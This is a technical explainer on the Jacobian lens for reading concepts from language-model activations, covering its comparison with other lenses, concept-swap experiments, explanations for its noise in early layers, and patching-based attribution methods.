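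Most of the lens's advantage in the paper's tests seems to come from including future tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version that includes only the current position and blocks the route through attention to other positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports that versions restricted to a single token did only mildly better than the logit lens, and that including future tokens accounts for the rest of the Jacobian lens's advantage. Correcting for the change of coordinates between layers, the original motivation for improving on the logit lens, therefore contributes less to the score than one might expect.

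The scoring may understate that contribution, because it counts a concept as found if it ranks at the top of the list at any layer. A concept that the one-position version finds in a middle layer may still be present near the final layer, where the logit lens can find it too. The reviewer reports that Gurnee and colleagues saw better readouts from the one-position version in the late-middle layers. A score that pools all layers is not much help to someone who wants to know what an early layer contains.

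### Why a concept should resemble its word

It isn't obvious why the model's internal direction for basketball should be connected to the output word "basketball", but the invited review offers an explanation. A model that solves a problem in several steps before writing anything has to keep the intermediate results in the residual stream. Many parts of the model may produce "basketball" and many others may need it, so it's efficient for all of them to use the same direction at a given layer. In some texts, the model uses the concept to output the word itself, which links the shared direction to that word.

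The reviewer also suggests how training might strengthen this link. Any direction would work as long as every part of the model used the same one. Individual training examples may push towards somewhat arbitrary directions, and these pushes cancel out over time, while many different examples each add a small push towards the direction of the output token. The review doesn't test this hypothesis directly. The argument also applies only to concepts that many parts of the model use. If only one later component uses a result, there is no particular reason for it to be stored in a form that resembles a word.

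### Derivatives and regressions

The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but it tends to show "red" where the J-lens shows "Mars". The review attributes this to how the two lenses are computed. The tuned lens uses a regression to estimate what the final layer will contain, given that the model currently represents Mars. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures what the model would be more likely to output in an arbitrary text if it represented Mars very slightly more strongly. Such a small change is not enough to trigger the further computation that leads from Mars to its colour.

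In a toy example, x is the strength of "Mars" in an activation. The final score for "Mars" is 0.5x. The score for "red" is zero until x exceeds 1, then rises as 4(x − 1), because the model looks up the colour only when the planet is clear enough. One text in a hundred is about Mars and has x = 2, and the rest have x = 0.

| | effect on "Mars" | effect on "red" |
|---|---|---|
| derivative in a text without Mars | 0.5 | 0 |
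| derivative in a text about Mars | 0.5 | 4 |
| average derivative | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| regression slope | 0.5 | 2 |

The regression puts "red" first because it compares texts that contain Mars with texts that don't, and the score for "red" differs by 4 between them. The J-lens, which uses the average derivative, puts "Mars" first instead of "red" because most of the texts in the average have nothing to do with Mars. The second row shows that making the change small isn't enough by itself. In a text that is already about Mars, the lookup is active and even a tiny change in x passes through it.

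The paper contains a reason not to treat the difference as a law. To motivate the template lens, Gurnee and colleagues cite Stein's lemma, which holds for a smooth function g of a normally distributed vector x with mean μ and covariance Σ:

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is an average derivative, and the right side is the set of coefficients that ordinary linear regression would find. If activations were normally distributed and nothing else affected the output, the two methods would agree exactly. The lemma doesn't apply to the toy example because "Mars" is absent from 99 texts and strong in one, which is far from a normal distribution. Real activations aren't normally distributed either, and the output also depends on other positions. A derivative may therefore show the present content where a regression shows its consequences, though how often this happens has to be tested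 by experiment.

The average derivative in the toy example also leaves out any effect that depends on a threshold most texts don't reach. If an early layer stored "Mars" in a form that had to pass several such thresholds before it could affect any word, "Mars" would be nearly missing from the average.

### Comparison with the other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues computed pass@k for each lens over a range of k on the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and combined the results into one score. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and typos.

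They also checked whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same concept. This is better evidence than the readout scores, because a lens could list the right word without having found the direction the model uses.

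The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and through most of the network it did worse than even the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature. It at least means that a next-token test can't show whether a J-lens works. According to the engineering post, the raw J-lens also trailed the logit lens on such a test with GPT-2 medium, because the matrix greatly amplified a few directions associated with grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, J + λI, improved the score at every layer. Some of this improvement is a return to the older method, since a very large λ turns the J-lens back into the logit lens. The result at layer 12 of 24 is more interesting because the mixture beat the logit lens there, by 0.294 to 0.275, but it comes from one small model.

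The paper tries several other changes to the recipe:

- **Target layer.** The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, although the formula refers to the last one. Including the last block sometimes added noisy tokens, possibly because that block specialises in adjusting the next-token prediction.
- **Attention.** A change in an activation can alter which positions the model attends to as well as what it copies from them. Holding the attention pattern fixed removes the first effect from the derivative, and sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.
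- **Averaging.** Some Jacobians contain extreme values, so Gurnee and colleagues tried medians and the exclusion of outliers. The mean with the second-to-last layer as target was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.
- **Texts.** Leaving out positions where the next token is punctuation or another symbol made no meaningful difference.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens is fairly insensitive to these choices. This holds for scores that pool all layers, but such scores could easily hide an improvement confined to the early layers.

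### Swapping two concepts

J-lens vectors can also be used to change what the model computes. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues take the two vectors v_s and v_t, put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and calculate

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of v_s and v_t that together best account for the activation h, and σ swaps these two amounts. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

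For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0) stand for "spider" and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant". An activation with 2 units of spider, 0.5 units of ant and an unrelated third coordinate of 7 is (2.3, 0.4, 7). Swapping the amounts of spider and ant gives (1.7, 1.6, 7). Before the swap, the activation's dot product with v_t is 1.7 rather than 0.5, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap and gives 0.5.

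On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations at every position, it answered "6", though neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. Over 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap changed the top answer to the one implied by the new concept in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

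Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers compute the number of legs from the animal. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Failures were common too. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and asked various questions about it. The swap almost always worked for countries, but it never worked for relations between numbers unless they doubled its strength. It tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the readout, possibly because the model's direction for a number doesn't match the J-lens vector for its token.

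A concept can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, interprets this as evidence that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact and that the swap disrupts only one. Likewise, the model may use a concept by another route even when the word for it is missing from a J-lens readout.

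### What the lens shows at each depth

On the question about the colour of the fourth planet, the J-lens shows "color" a little over a third of the way up Sonnet 4.5, then "Mars", and finally "red". In the layers before "color" appears, its output is about as noisy as the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses at 25 evenly spaced layers, again numbered from 0 to 100.

| Depth | J-lens readout | Relation to the logit lens |
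|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | mostly noise | vectors for the same token are almost perpendicular, and the top tokens almost never match |
| 38–58 | intermediate concepts appear, often ones that the logit lens misses | similarity of the vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7, but the top tokens still rarely match |
| 62–92 | intermediate concepts | readouts become increasingly alike |
| above 92 | the next token | nearly identical |

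Several other measurements also put the start of the readable band at about 38. Below it, the scores for different tokens look much like random numbers, and no small group of tokens stands out. The top token also changes from one position to the next about as often as it would if positions were shuffled. Within the band, some concepts stay at the top across many positions. The researchers estimate that an activation in the band typically contains about 25 J-lens vectors at above-chance strength, compared with almost none in the first third of the layers. Even there, these vectors account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what a layer contains never appears in the readout.

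In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie in a small part of the available space, so the directions for different words have little room to differ. At about 38, the vectors spread out to cover most of the space. This change is a property of the matrix J(l) and doesn't depend on the activation being read.

Within the band, the order in which concepts appear can match the order in which the model computes them. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three are missing from the lens's list in the first third of the layers and begin to climb together, but 21 reaches the top at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers confirmed this order without the lens. They took the average activation over prompts where the first result was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it was 21,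 and added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. Adding it at around layer 71 changed the answer, while adding it much earlier or later had no effect. The corresponding change to 42 worked at around layer 79. This suggests that, at least for this sum, the lens didn't miss an earlier "21" that the model was already using in that form.

The boundary at 38 is approximate. The 25 sampled layers are about four points apart, which makes any transition look sharper than it is, and the paper notes that some models change more gradually. Most of these measurements also come from the lens itself, so they would look much the same if the early layers contained many concepts that the lens couldn't read.

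One experiment avoids this problem. Using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", the researchers replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then recorded which country's activation the result was closer to at each layer. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it switched abruptly from one country to the other as the proportions changed, and even an equal mixture usually ended up close to one of them. Gurnee and colleagues relate this to a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, and *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses how far the comparison holds.

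The experiment shows that something changes in the model at about the depth where the lens starts to work, but it doesn't show that earlier layers are empty. The switch was already becoming sharper from about layer 21, and a layer that holds a mixture of France and China still holds information about both. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers, well inside the region where most readouts are noise. That name was the input token at that position, so the model didn't have to infer it.

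## Why the Jacobian lens is noisy in early layers

Backpropagation gives the exact Jacobian for each text, apart from rounding, so the noise must come from how the J-lens uses the derivatives. Each derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one particular activation, but the J-lens averages them and multiplies the average by a whole activation from another text. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tentatively attributes the noise to errors that build up on the way back from the last layer, but doesn't measure them. Other researchers have identified more specific causes: the curvature of the later layers, the distribution of the activations, cancellation in the average, and a few huge values.

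### One matrix for many non-linear layers

Close to an activation h₀, any smooth function f is nearly linear:

f(h₀ + δ) ≈ f(h₀) + J δ

The approximation's error shrinks faster than δ. The function's curvature, meaning how quickly J changes from point to point, determines how large δ can be before the approximation fails. A readout multiplies J by the full activation, so the step is not small.

Suppose each layer turns a concept of strength x into x + 0.1x². The slope at x = 0 is 1, and it stays 1 however many of these layers are stacked. The derivative therefore predicts that a concept of strength 1 still has strength 1 at the end.

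| Layers crossed | Predicted strength | Actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.13 |

Each layer is only mildly non-linear, but it acts on the discrepancy left by earlier layers, so the discrepancy can grow. Normalisation prevents runaway growth in a real model, though it is also non-linear. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes noise that compounds through the normalisation steps and through gated MLPs, in which one half of the block multiplies the other. To reduce this noise, the R-lens uses relevance-propagation rules that change the backward pass at these two places.

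Some of the error would remain even with the best possible matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, define f as the map from an activation to the average final residual stream at the same and later positions. If μ is the mean activation and W* is the matrix that predicts f(h) best, the unavoidable error is

ε_lin² = E‖f(h) − E[f(h)] − W*(h − μ)‖²

They estimated this error for each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and it fell as the layer got closer to the output. The curvature explanation predicts this fall, but the fall is weak evidence for it, because the error has to reach zero at the last layer, where there is nothing left to approximate. The size of the error in the whole final vector also doesn't determine which tokens will be at the top of the list. A large error spread evenly over thousands of directions might leave "Mars" in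 first place, while a small one in the wrong direction could replace it with "zinho".

The worst curvature might be at about 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's depth, where activations in the experiment with mixed country names began to switch abruptly from one country to the other. A lens for an early layer has to describe how a change at that layer carries through the switch. A simple model of the switch is 1/(1 + e^(−20x)), where x is the balance between the two countries. Its slope is 5 at the midpoint and about 0.001 at x = 0.5 on either side. Under this model, a text that clearly mentions France would contribute almost nothing to the average derivative, and a few ambiguous texts would supply most of it. Lenses for layers after the switch wouldn't have this problem. This would explain why the readable band begins where it does, but nobody has yet measured the derivatives on either side of the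 switch to check.

### The average derivative and the best linear predictor

W* is what a linear regression would find, and by Stein's lemma it equals the J-lens's average derivative if activations are normally distributed, or Gaussian. Yan and colleagues derive this by integration by parts. In one dimension, for a smooth density p that fades quickly enough at both ends,

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = −E[f(h) s(h)]

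where s(h) = p′(h)/p(h), known as the score, is the slope of the log density. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score is the straight line −(h − μ)/σ². Putting this into the formula gives E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ², which is the regression slope. For any other distribution the score is not a straight line, and the two slopes can differ.

If f(h) = h³ and h has mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is E[3h²] = 3 for every distribution of h. The regression slope is E[h · h³]/E[h²] = E[h⁴], which depends on the distribution, so the slope differs from the average derivative by E[h⁴] − 3.

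| Distribution of h | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 3 | 3 |
| uniform between −√3 and √3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0 in 99% of cases, otherwise 10 or −10 | 3 | 100 |

A line can fit poorly even when the two slopes are equal. In the normal case, the best line still misses 40% of the variance of h³, and curvature makes this error unavoidable for any line. In the uniform case, the best line misses 16%, while a line with slope 3, the average derivative, misses 53%. The gap is largest for the last distribution, where the regression line fits perfectly because 10³ is 100 times 10, but a line with slope 3 gives 30 instead of 1,000.

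For activations with many coordinates, Yan and colleagues give the gap as

W* − E[J] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

where r(h) is the difference between the real score and the score of a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The gap is zero if the activations are normal. It is also zero if f is linear, since both methods then find the same matrix, so a gap requires curvature as well as an unusual distribution.

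Yan and colleagues add the squared size of this gap to ε_lin² to get the total error. In the uniform example, 0.62 from curvature plus 1.2² from the gap gives exactly the mean squared error of the line with slope 3, which is 2.06. With many coordinates, the sum is exact only if activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't, as the two coordinates that dominated Pythia 12B's covariance show. On Qwen3-8B, the gap also shrank towards the output, and they report that the measured total error agreed with their theory. They conclude that the two errors together explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

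*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that the argument relies on the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma. Hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Their distribution is closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

The objection is a good argument against treating the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear predictor. It is a weaker argument against the explanation of early noise, because the formula for the gap doesn't assume normal activations, and heavier tails can make the gap larger. But heavy tails aren't specific to early layers. Pythia 12B's two outlier coordinates, for example, are missing from the very first layers. If the gap is widest in those layers, curvature is probably the main cause.

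A gap between the J-lens and W* may not be a fault, because a J-lens that matched W* would presumably skip ahead from "Mars" to "red", as the tuned lens does. Yan and colleagues' error measures how poorly the lens predicts the final residual stream, and the J-lens was already known to predict it poorly even in layers where its readouts are good.

### Responses that cancel in the average

Ostrow and colleagues focus on the averaging. They take a direction v in the activations at one layer and follow a small change along it to positions τ tokens later, in many different contexts. K(c, τ) is the Jacobian for context c and distance τ. Three quantities describe the response:

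- The size a is the average length of K(c, τ)v over all contexts and distances.
- Lag coherence compares this with the length that remains after averaging over distances within each context. It is 1 if the change has the same effect on every later position.
- Context coherence compares that length with what remains after averaging over contexts as well. It is 1 if the change has the same effect in every text.

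Both coherences are between 0 and 1, and multiplying the three gives the length of the lens's response:

‖J v‖ = a × lag coherence × context coherence

Suppose a change along v produces a response of length 1 in each of two contexts, but the responses point 60 degrees to opposite sides of a common direction. The sideways parts cancel, and the average has length cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees the average is zero, so the lens would miss v even though the model responds to it at full strength in both contexts.

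Ostrow and colleagues built a small prediction task in which this happens. A key symbol determines whether the next observation shows a hidden state correctly or inverted. If both settings of the key are equally common, the state matters every time, but its average effect in the ideal predictor is zero. They then trained two-layer transformers on three hidden states with keys of different reliability. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order. However, its readings were noisier than in their other tests, and the transformers responded more coherently to the least consistent state than the theory implied.

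Negation could behave like the key. If "not" reverses the effect of whatever follows it, its direction has no constant effect on any one word. The same may be true of much of what early layers compute, such as a word's grammatical role or whether a fragment continues the previous one. This is plausible, but it isn't a result from the paper.

#### Leftover noise

Cancellation weakens the signal, and averaging over a limited number of texts also leaves noise. Suppose that strengthening "Mars" raises the score of the word "Mars" by 0.1 in every context, but also changes every token's score by about 1, up or down at random depending on the context. Averaging over 1,000 independent contexts shrinks the random part to about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

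That noise is only a third of the shared effect, but a lens has to rank the whole vocabulary. Among 32,000 tokens, about 25 would score above 0.1 by chance, and "Mars" would miss the top ten more often than not. With 10,000 contexts, the noise would be 0.01 and "Mars" would almost always come first. With 25 contexts, the noise would be 0.2, twice the shared effect. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses on Hugging Face, uses 25 texts per lens. Each text provides many positions, but they share a topic and a style, so they aren't fully independent contexts.

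If sampling noise were the main cause of noisy early readouts, fitting the lens on more texts would make them clearer. In *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, refitting the lens for GPT-2 small on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the results, though it should have cut the sampling noise by more than half. The expected token still ranked between about 9,000 and 13,000 in the first three layers. That token was the model's next-token prediction, which the J-lens isn't designed to find, but more texts also did little to improve the lens's results on intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. Cancellation fits these results better, because more texts only give a more precise estimate of an average that is already close to zero.

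Ostrow and colleagues also derive a limit on how much of the context-specific response remains after averaging. They split each Jacobian into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to one context, and assume that the specific part is typically no larger than the strongest shared response. If the specific responses in different contexts overlap by a fraction η on average, what remains of them after averaging is at most √η times the strongest shared response. An overlap of 1% therefore leaves at most 10%. That is too little to hide the strongest directions of the lens, but it could hide a concept whose shared response is below 10% of the strongest.

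#### Growth over many layers

The size factor may also be a problem in early layers. In the simplest version of the theory, a change along each direction grows or shrinks by a fixed factor per layer. If two changes start at the same size, and one grows by 10% per layer and the other by 5%, the first is 1.6 times as large after ten layers and 4 times as large after thirty. A lens for an early layer would then respond mostly to the few directions that grow fastest, whatever else the activation contained. This fits the finding that the J-lens vectors for different words are crowded into a small part of the space in early layers of Sonnet 4.5. The connection is an inference, because Ostrow and colleagues didn't measure growth from early layers.

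An average Jacobian can also differ from every Jacobian that went into it. For example, the Jacobian for one text might stretch two directions by factors of 1 and 0.1, and the Jacobian for another text by 0.1 and 1. Each stretches one direction ten times as much as the other, but their average stretches both by 0.55. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, on texts that ranged from Swahili Wikipedia to recipes and SQL code, and found that the mean's pattern of stretching was visibly different from that of the individual Jacobians.

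#### Tests on open models

For each of the four models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), Ostrow and colleagues fitted a J-lens on 512 Wikipedia articles and took its 50 strongest directions. They measured the three factors on news articles, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes that were not used to fit the lens. The J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model, and all three factors declined steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Directions from three standard methods of analysing activations showed much less order. The directions that explain the most variance sometimes had responses as large as those of the J-lens directions, so response size alone doesn't distinguish the lens.

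This pattern partly follows from the definition of the lens's strongest directions, which are those with the largest product of the three factors. The useful findings are that the pattern held on new kinds of text and that both coherences contributed to it. All the measurements ran from the middle block to the last one, so they show what the lens favours at a depth where it works, but not whether coherence is lower in early layers.

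*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average Jacobian with the exact one for the activation being read, which should help if averaging is the main source of noise. This made the lens better at predicting the model's output in all three models tested, but pass@10 for intermediate concepts hardly changed in Qwen-2.5 7B (0.407 to 0.414) and fell in OLMo-2 7B (0.507 to 0.393) and LLaMA-3.2 3B (0.604 to 0.483). So averaging out what is specific to one context seems to help more than it hurts, at least on these pass@10 scores, which use the best result from several layers and mostly reflect the later ones.

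#### Layers that undo each other's work

Cancellation can also happen inside a single text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear between layers further apart.

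The Jacobian of a single layer shows that the layer reverses some directions one for one. If a layer responds to a change v by adding −v, none of the change is left for later layers, and the J-lens gives that direction no weight. Giving it no weight would be correct, since the model has discarded the content. It would also mean that part of an early activation is temporary material that a lens based on later effects can't show and probably shouldn't.

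The corrections also depend on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation, and became more frequent later in a text. Early Jacobians that pass through many of these layers should therefore vary more from text to text, which would lower context coherence. But mutual correction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 doesn't show this opposition at all and its J-lens readouts are still very poor in early layers.

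### A few huge values

The first tokens of a text often both have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates, and act as attention sinks, which draw heavy attention regardless of their meaning. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the two occur together largely because of how modern transformers are built.

A massive activation distorts the Jacobian through normalisation. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of about 1 each has a length of about 64. If one coordinate rises to 1,000, the length becomes about 1,002, and normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates to about a sixteenth of their usual size. The blocks at that position then respond much less to ordinary changes, so a Jacobian computed there describes the model in an unusual state.

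These positions also have disproportionate weight in the average. In the reference code, the first 16 tokens of a 128-token text make up 12.5% of the tokens but account for 23% of the pairs of source and target positions. Leaving them out should reduce the noise if they are its source.

Skipping the first positions helped a lot on GPT-2 small. The expected token's median rank, averaged over early layers, fell from 8,320 with no positions excluded to 1,937 with 16 excluded and 408 with 32 excluded. This is the clearest case where targeting a proposed cause changed early readouts. It doesn't separate the effects of massive activations and attention sinks, because skipping the first positions removes both. The further gain between 16 and 32 suggests that something else is unusual about early positions, perhaps just that they have little context. Even at 408, the J-lens did much worse than the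 logit lens, and Sonnet 4.5 showed no comparable gain.

Huge values can also affect the readout. If a coordinate is always near 1,000 and the matrix adds a tenth of it to the score for a comma, the comma gains 100 points on every text, and a concept that contributes 2 or 3 points will rank below it. Something similar happened when the GPT-2 replication kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries. The J-lens then appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries were in two of the three coordinates where GPT-2 is known to have massive activations. The largest entries were therefore the least informative, and they scored well only because common tokens are often the right next token.

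### Directions that real activations never take

Real text produces activations in only a small part of activation space. Mackey and colleagues treat this part as a curved surface. At each activation, tangent directions run along the surface, towards other activations that real text could produce, and normal directions lead off it. A Jacobian covers both kinds of direction, so it also describes how the model would respond to activations that never occur.

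The model's behaviour on real text doesn't determine the normal part. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and y is always 0. One model outputs x and another outputs x + 5y. Their outputs are the same on every text, but their derivatives with respect to y are 0 and 5, so a J-lens would give different readouts for them. Mackey and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a function's average Jacobian can change almost arbitrarily while its values on the surface stay the same. In a trained network, the normal part is less arbitrary, since the same weights have to produce sensible outputs for many different activations.

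Removing the normal part might therefore make the lens cleaner. Mackey and colleagues estimated the tangent directions from how each activation would move if similar tokens replaced those in the text. They built one lens from the tangent part of each Jacobian and another from the normal part, and computed pass@10 for each lens on 371 prompts.

| Model | Full J-lens | Tangent part only | Normal part only |
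|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.404 | 0.272 | 0.348 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.477 | 0.189 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.596 | 0.367 | 0.566 |

When the lens was split, most of the signal was in the normal part. This is partly expected, because the estimated tangent directions made up only about 3–17% of the dimensions, depending on the model and layer. Splitting the activation instead gave a different result. In Qwen, reading only the tangent part of the activation raised pass@10 from 0.407 to 0.546, while reading only the normal part scored 0.011. So some of the noise in that model came from the activation rather than the matrix. In OLMo and LLaMA, reading only the tangent part lowered pass@10 somewhat, though in LLaMA it still scored much higher than the normal part.

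The two results are compatible if a direction can be tangent to the surface in one text and normal to it in another. The direction for "Mars" may be tangent in a text about planets, where Venus could easily have appeared instead. In a recipe, it points off the surface. Most of the texts used to compute an average Jacobian have nothing to do with Mars, so the lens's direction for "Mars" comes mostly from texts where that direction is normal. In those texts, the derivative is also least likely to include the step from Mars to red. If so, the J-lens can find intermediate concepts because of the normal part, which training constrains only indirectly.

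Mackey and colleagues found that the tangent part does worse partly because it cancels when Jacobians are averaged. They measured coherence as the squared size of the average Jacobian divided by the average squared size of the individual ones. At layer 4, the tangent part's coherence was about 0.6 times that of the full matrix in all three models. By layer 24 this ratio had dropped to 0.13 in Qwen and LLaMA but was still 0.60 in OLMo, where it fell only in the last few layers. Tangent cancellation is worst near the output, where readouts are good, so it can't explain why they are bad at layer 4.

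These figures don't rule out cancellation in general, because they are relative to the full Jacobian. Near the output, the full Jacobian approaches the identity matrix and is almost the same in every text, so the ratio could fall with depth simply because the full matrix becomes more coherent. Low coherence of the full Jacobian at layer 4 would be evidence for Ostrow and colleagues' explanation, but we can't infer that coherence from the relative figures.

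### What has been measured in early layers

The causes differ in how directly anyone has tested them at the depths where the lens fails.

| Proposed cause | Evidence from early layers |
|---|---|
| Curvature and non-normal activations | Measured across Qwen3-8B; errors grow with distance from the output, but no test links them to bad readouts |
| Inconsistent responses across positions and contexts | Inferred; the tests on open models start at the middle block |
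| Too few texts | Tested on GPT-2; more texts barely helped |
| Neighbouring layers that undo each other's work | Measured, mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers; its effect on readouts is inferred |
| Unusual first positions, including massive activations | Tested on GPT-2; excluding them improved early ranks about twentyfold |
| Cancellation in the tangent part | Measured from layer 4; worse in late layers |

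Researchers could test the cancellation theory directly, without much difficulty, by computing the three factors at several early layers for directions known to matter there, such as the one that separates basketball players from other athletes. If the responses were large but inconsistent across contexts, averaging would explain why the J-lens leaves out "basketball". If they were small in every context, the omission would be correct, at least as far as small changes can show.

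Changing the backward pass also tests the causes, because it does not change the model or its activations. If the same activation becomes readable, the ordinary derivative was at least part of the problem. The R-lens changes the backward pass with relevance rules and finds "basketball" at layer 4, where the J-lens does not. But the improvement may depend on what one is looking for. *U-Space* (2026), which uses J-lens directions to study uncertainty in language models, found no improvement from the R-lens in the early layers.

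## Measuring what early layers contribute to the output

Even if a lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, the model may not be using the concept. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how the activation affects the answer. This measurement doesn't require translating the activation into words, so it also works when the readout is nonsense.

### Direct logit attribution

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state at "of" is the sum of the token's embedding and all the vectors that blocks have added at that position. Normalisation then divides this sum by a number σ that depends on its length. If we hold σ at its value from the actual run, the score for "basketball" splits into one term per block:

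logit(basketball) = Σ w · b_i / σ

Here w is the row of the unembedding matrix for "basketball", and b_i is the vector that block i added, counting the embedding as a block. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, applies the logit lens to each block's output separately. One forward pass gives the terms for all the blocks.

The terms cover only the direct path from a block to the output, but early blocks have most of their effect by changing what later blocks do. When an early MLP adds facts about Michael Jordan at the "Jordan" position, its term is exactly zero, because the model computes the next word after "of" from the final state at "of" alone. The MLP's contribution is counted in the term for whichever later attention block copies those facts to "of". In *AtP*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out that direct effects therefore can't locate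 components that contribute only through later ones.

Even at the last position, the direct share shrinks as the number of later blocks grows. Suppose each later block makes a change 10% larger without altering its direction. After four blocks, the change is 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times its original size, and the direct path accounts for 68% of the total. After forty blocks, it is 45 times its original size, and the direct path accounts for 2%. Real blocks also alter the change's direction, so an early block's direct term may favor different words from its total effect.

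### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used to locate detokenization, measures the total effect. It also goes by the names causal tracing and interchange intervention, according to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The procedure needs two prompts that differ in one detail, and a score such as the difference between two answers' logits:

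1. Run the first prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the second prompt and record the score.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record how much the score has changed, then repeat step 3 for the next activation.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives an example from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should predict "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Patching early-layer activations from the first prompt into the second restores "Mary" only if the patch is at the name in the second clause. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position. Direct logit attribution would give the early activations at that name no credit.

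However, an activation can have a large effect without already containing the answer. Replacing the embedding of the second-clause name also restores "Mary", because it changes the input. Nanda stresses that this experiment tracks where the information about the name is, not what the model computes from it. As with Patchscopes, the later layers may still have to compute the answer.

An early component can also look decisive or irrelevant depending on which run receives the patch. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the answer on its own. Copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted output into the clean run leaves the answer unchanged, because the other head still supplies it.

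Each patch requires one forward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons to patch across a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Patching whole residual-stream activations takes far fewer passes. An eight-token prompt in a 32-layer model needs only 256, which is practical for someone checking a few early readouts.

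### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from gradients. If a is the original activation, a′ its replacement and M the score, the estimate is

change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken at a. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Nanda counts this as about four forward passes, which makes it some 30,000 times cheaper than patching in the GPT-2 XL example. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the same approximation to score the connections between components, and it beat the earlier automated methods for finding the parts of a model that perform a task.

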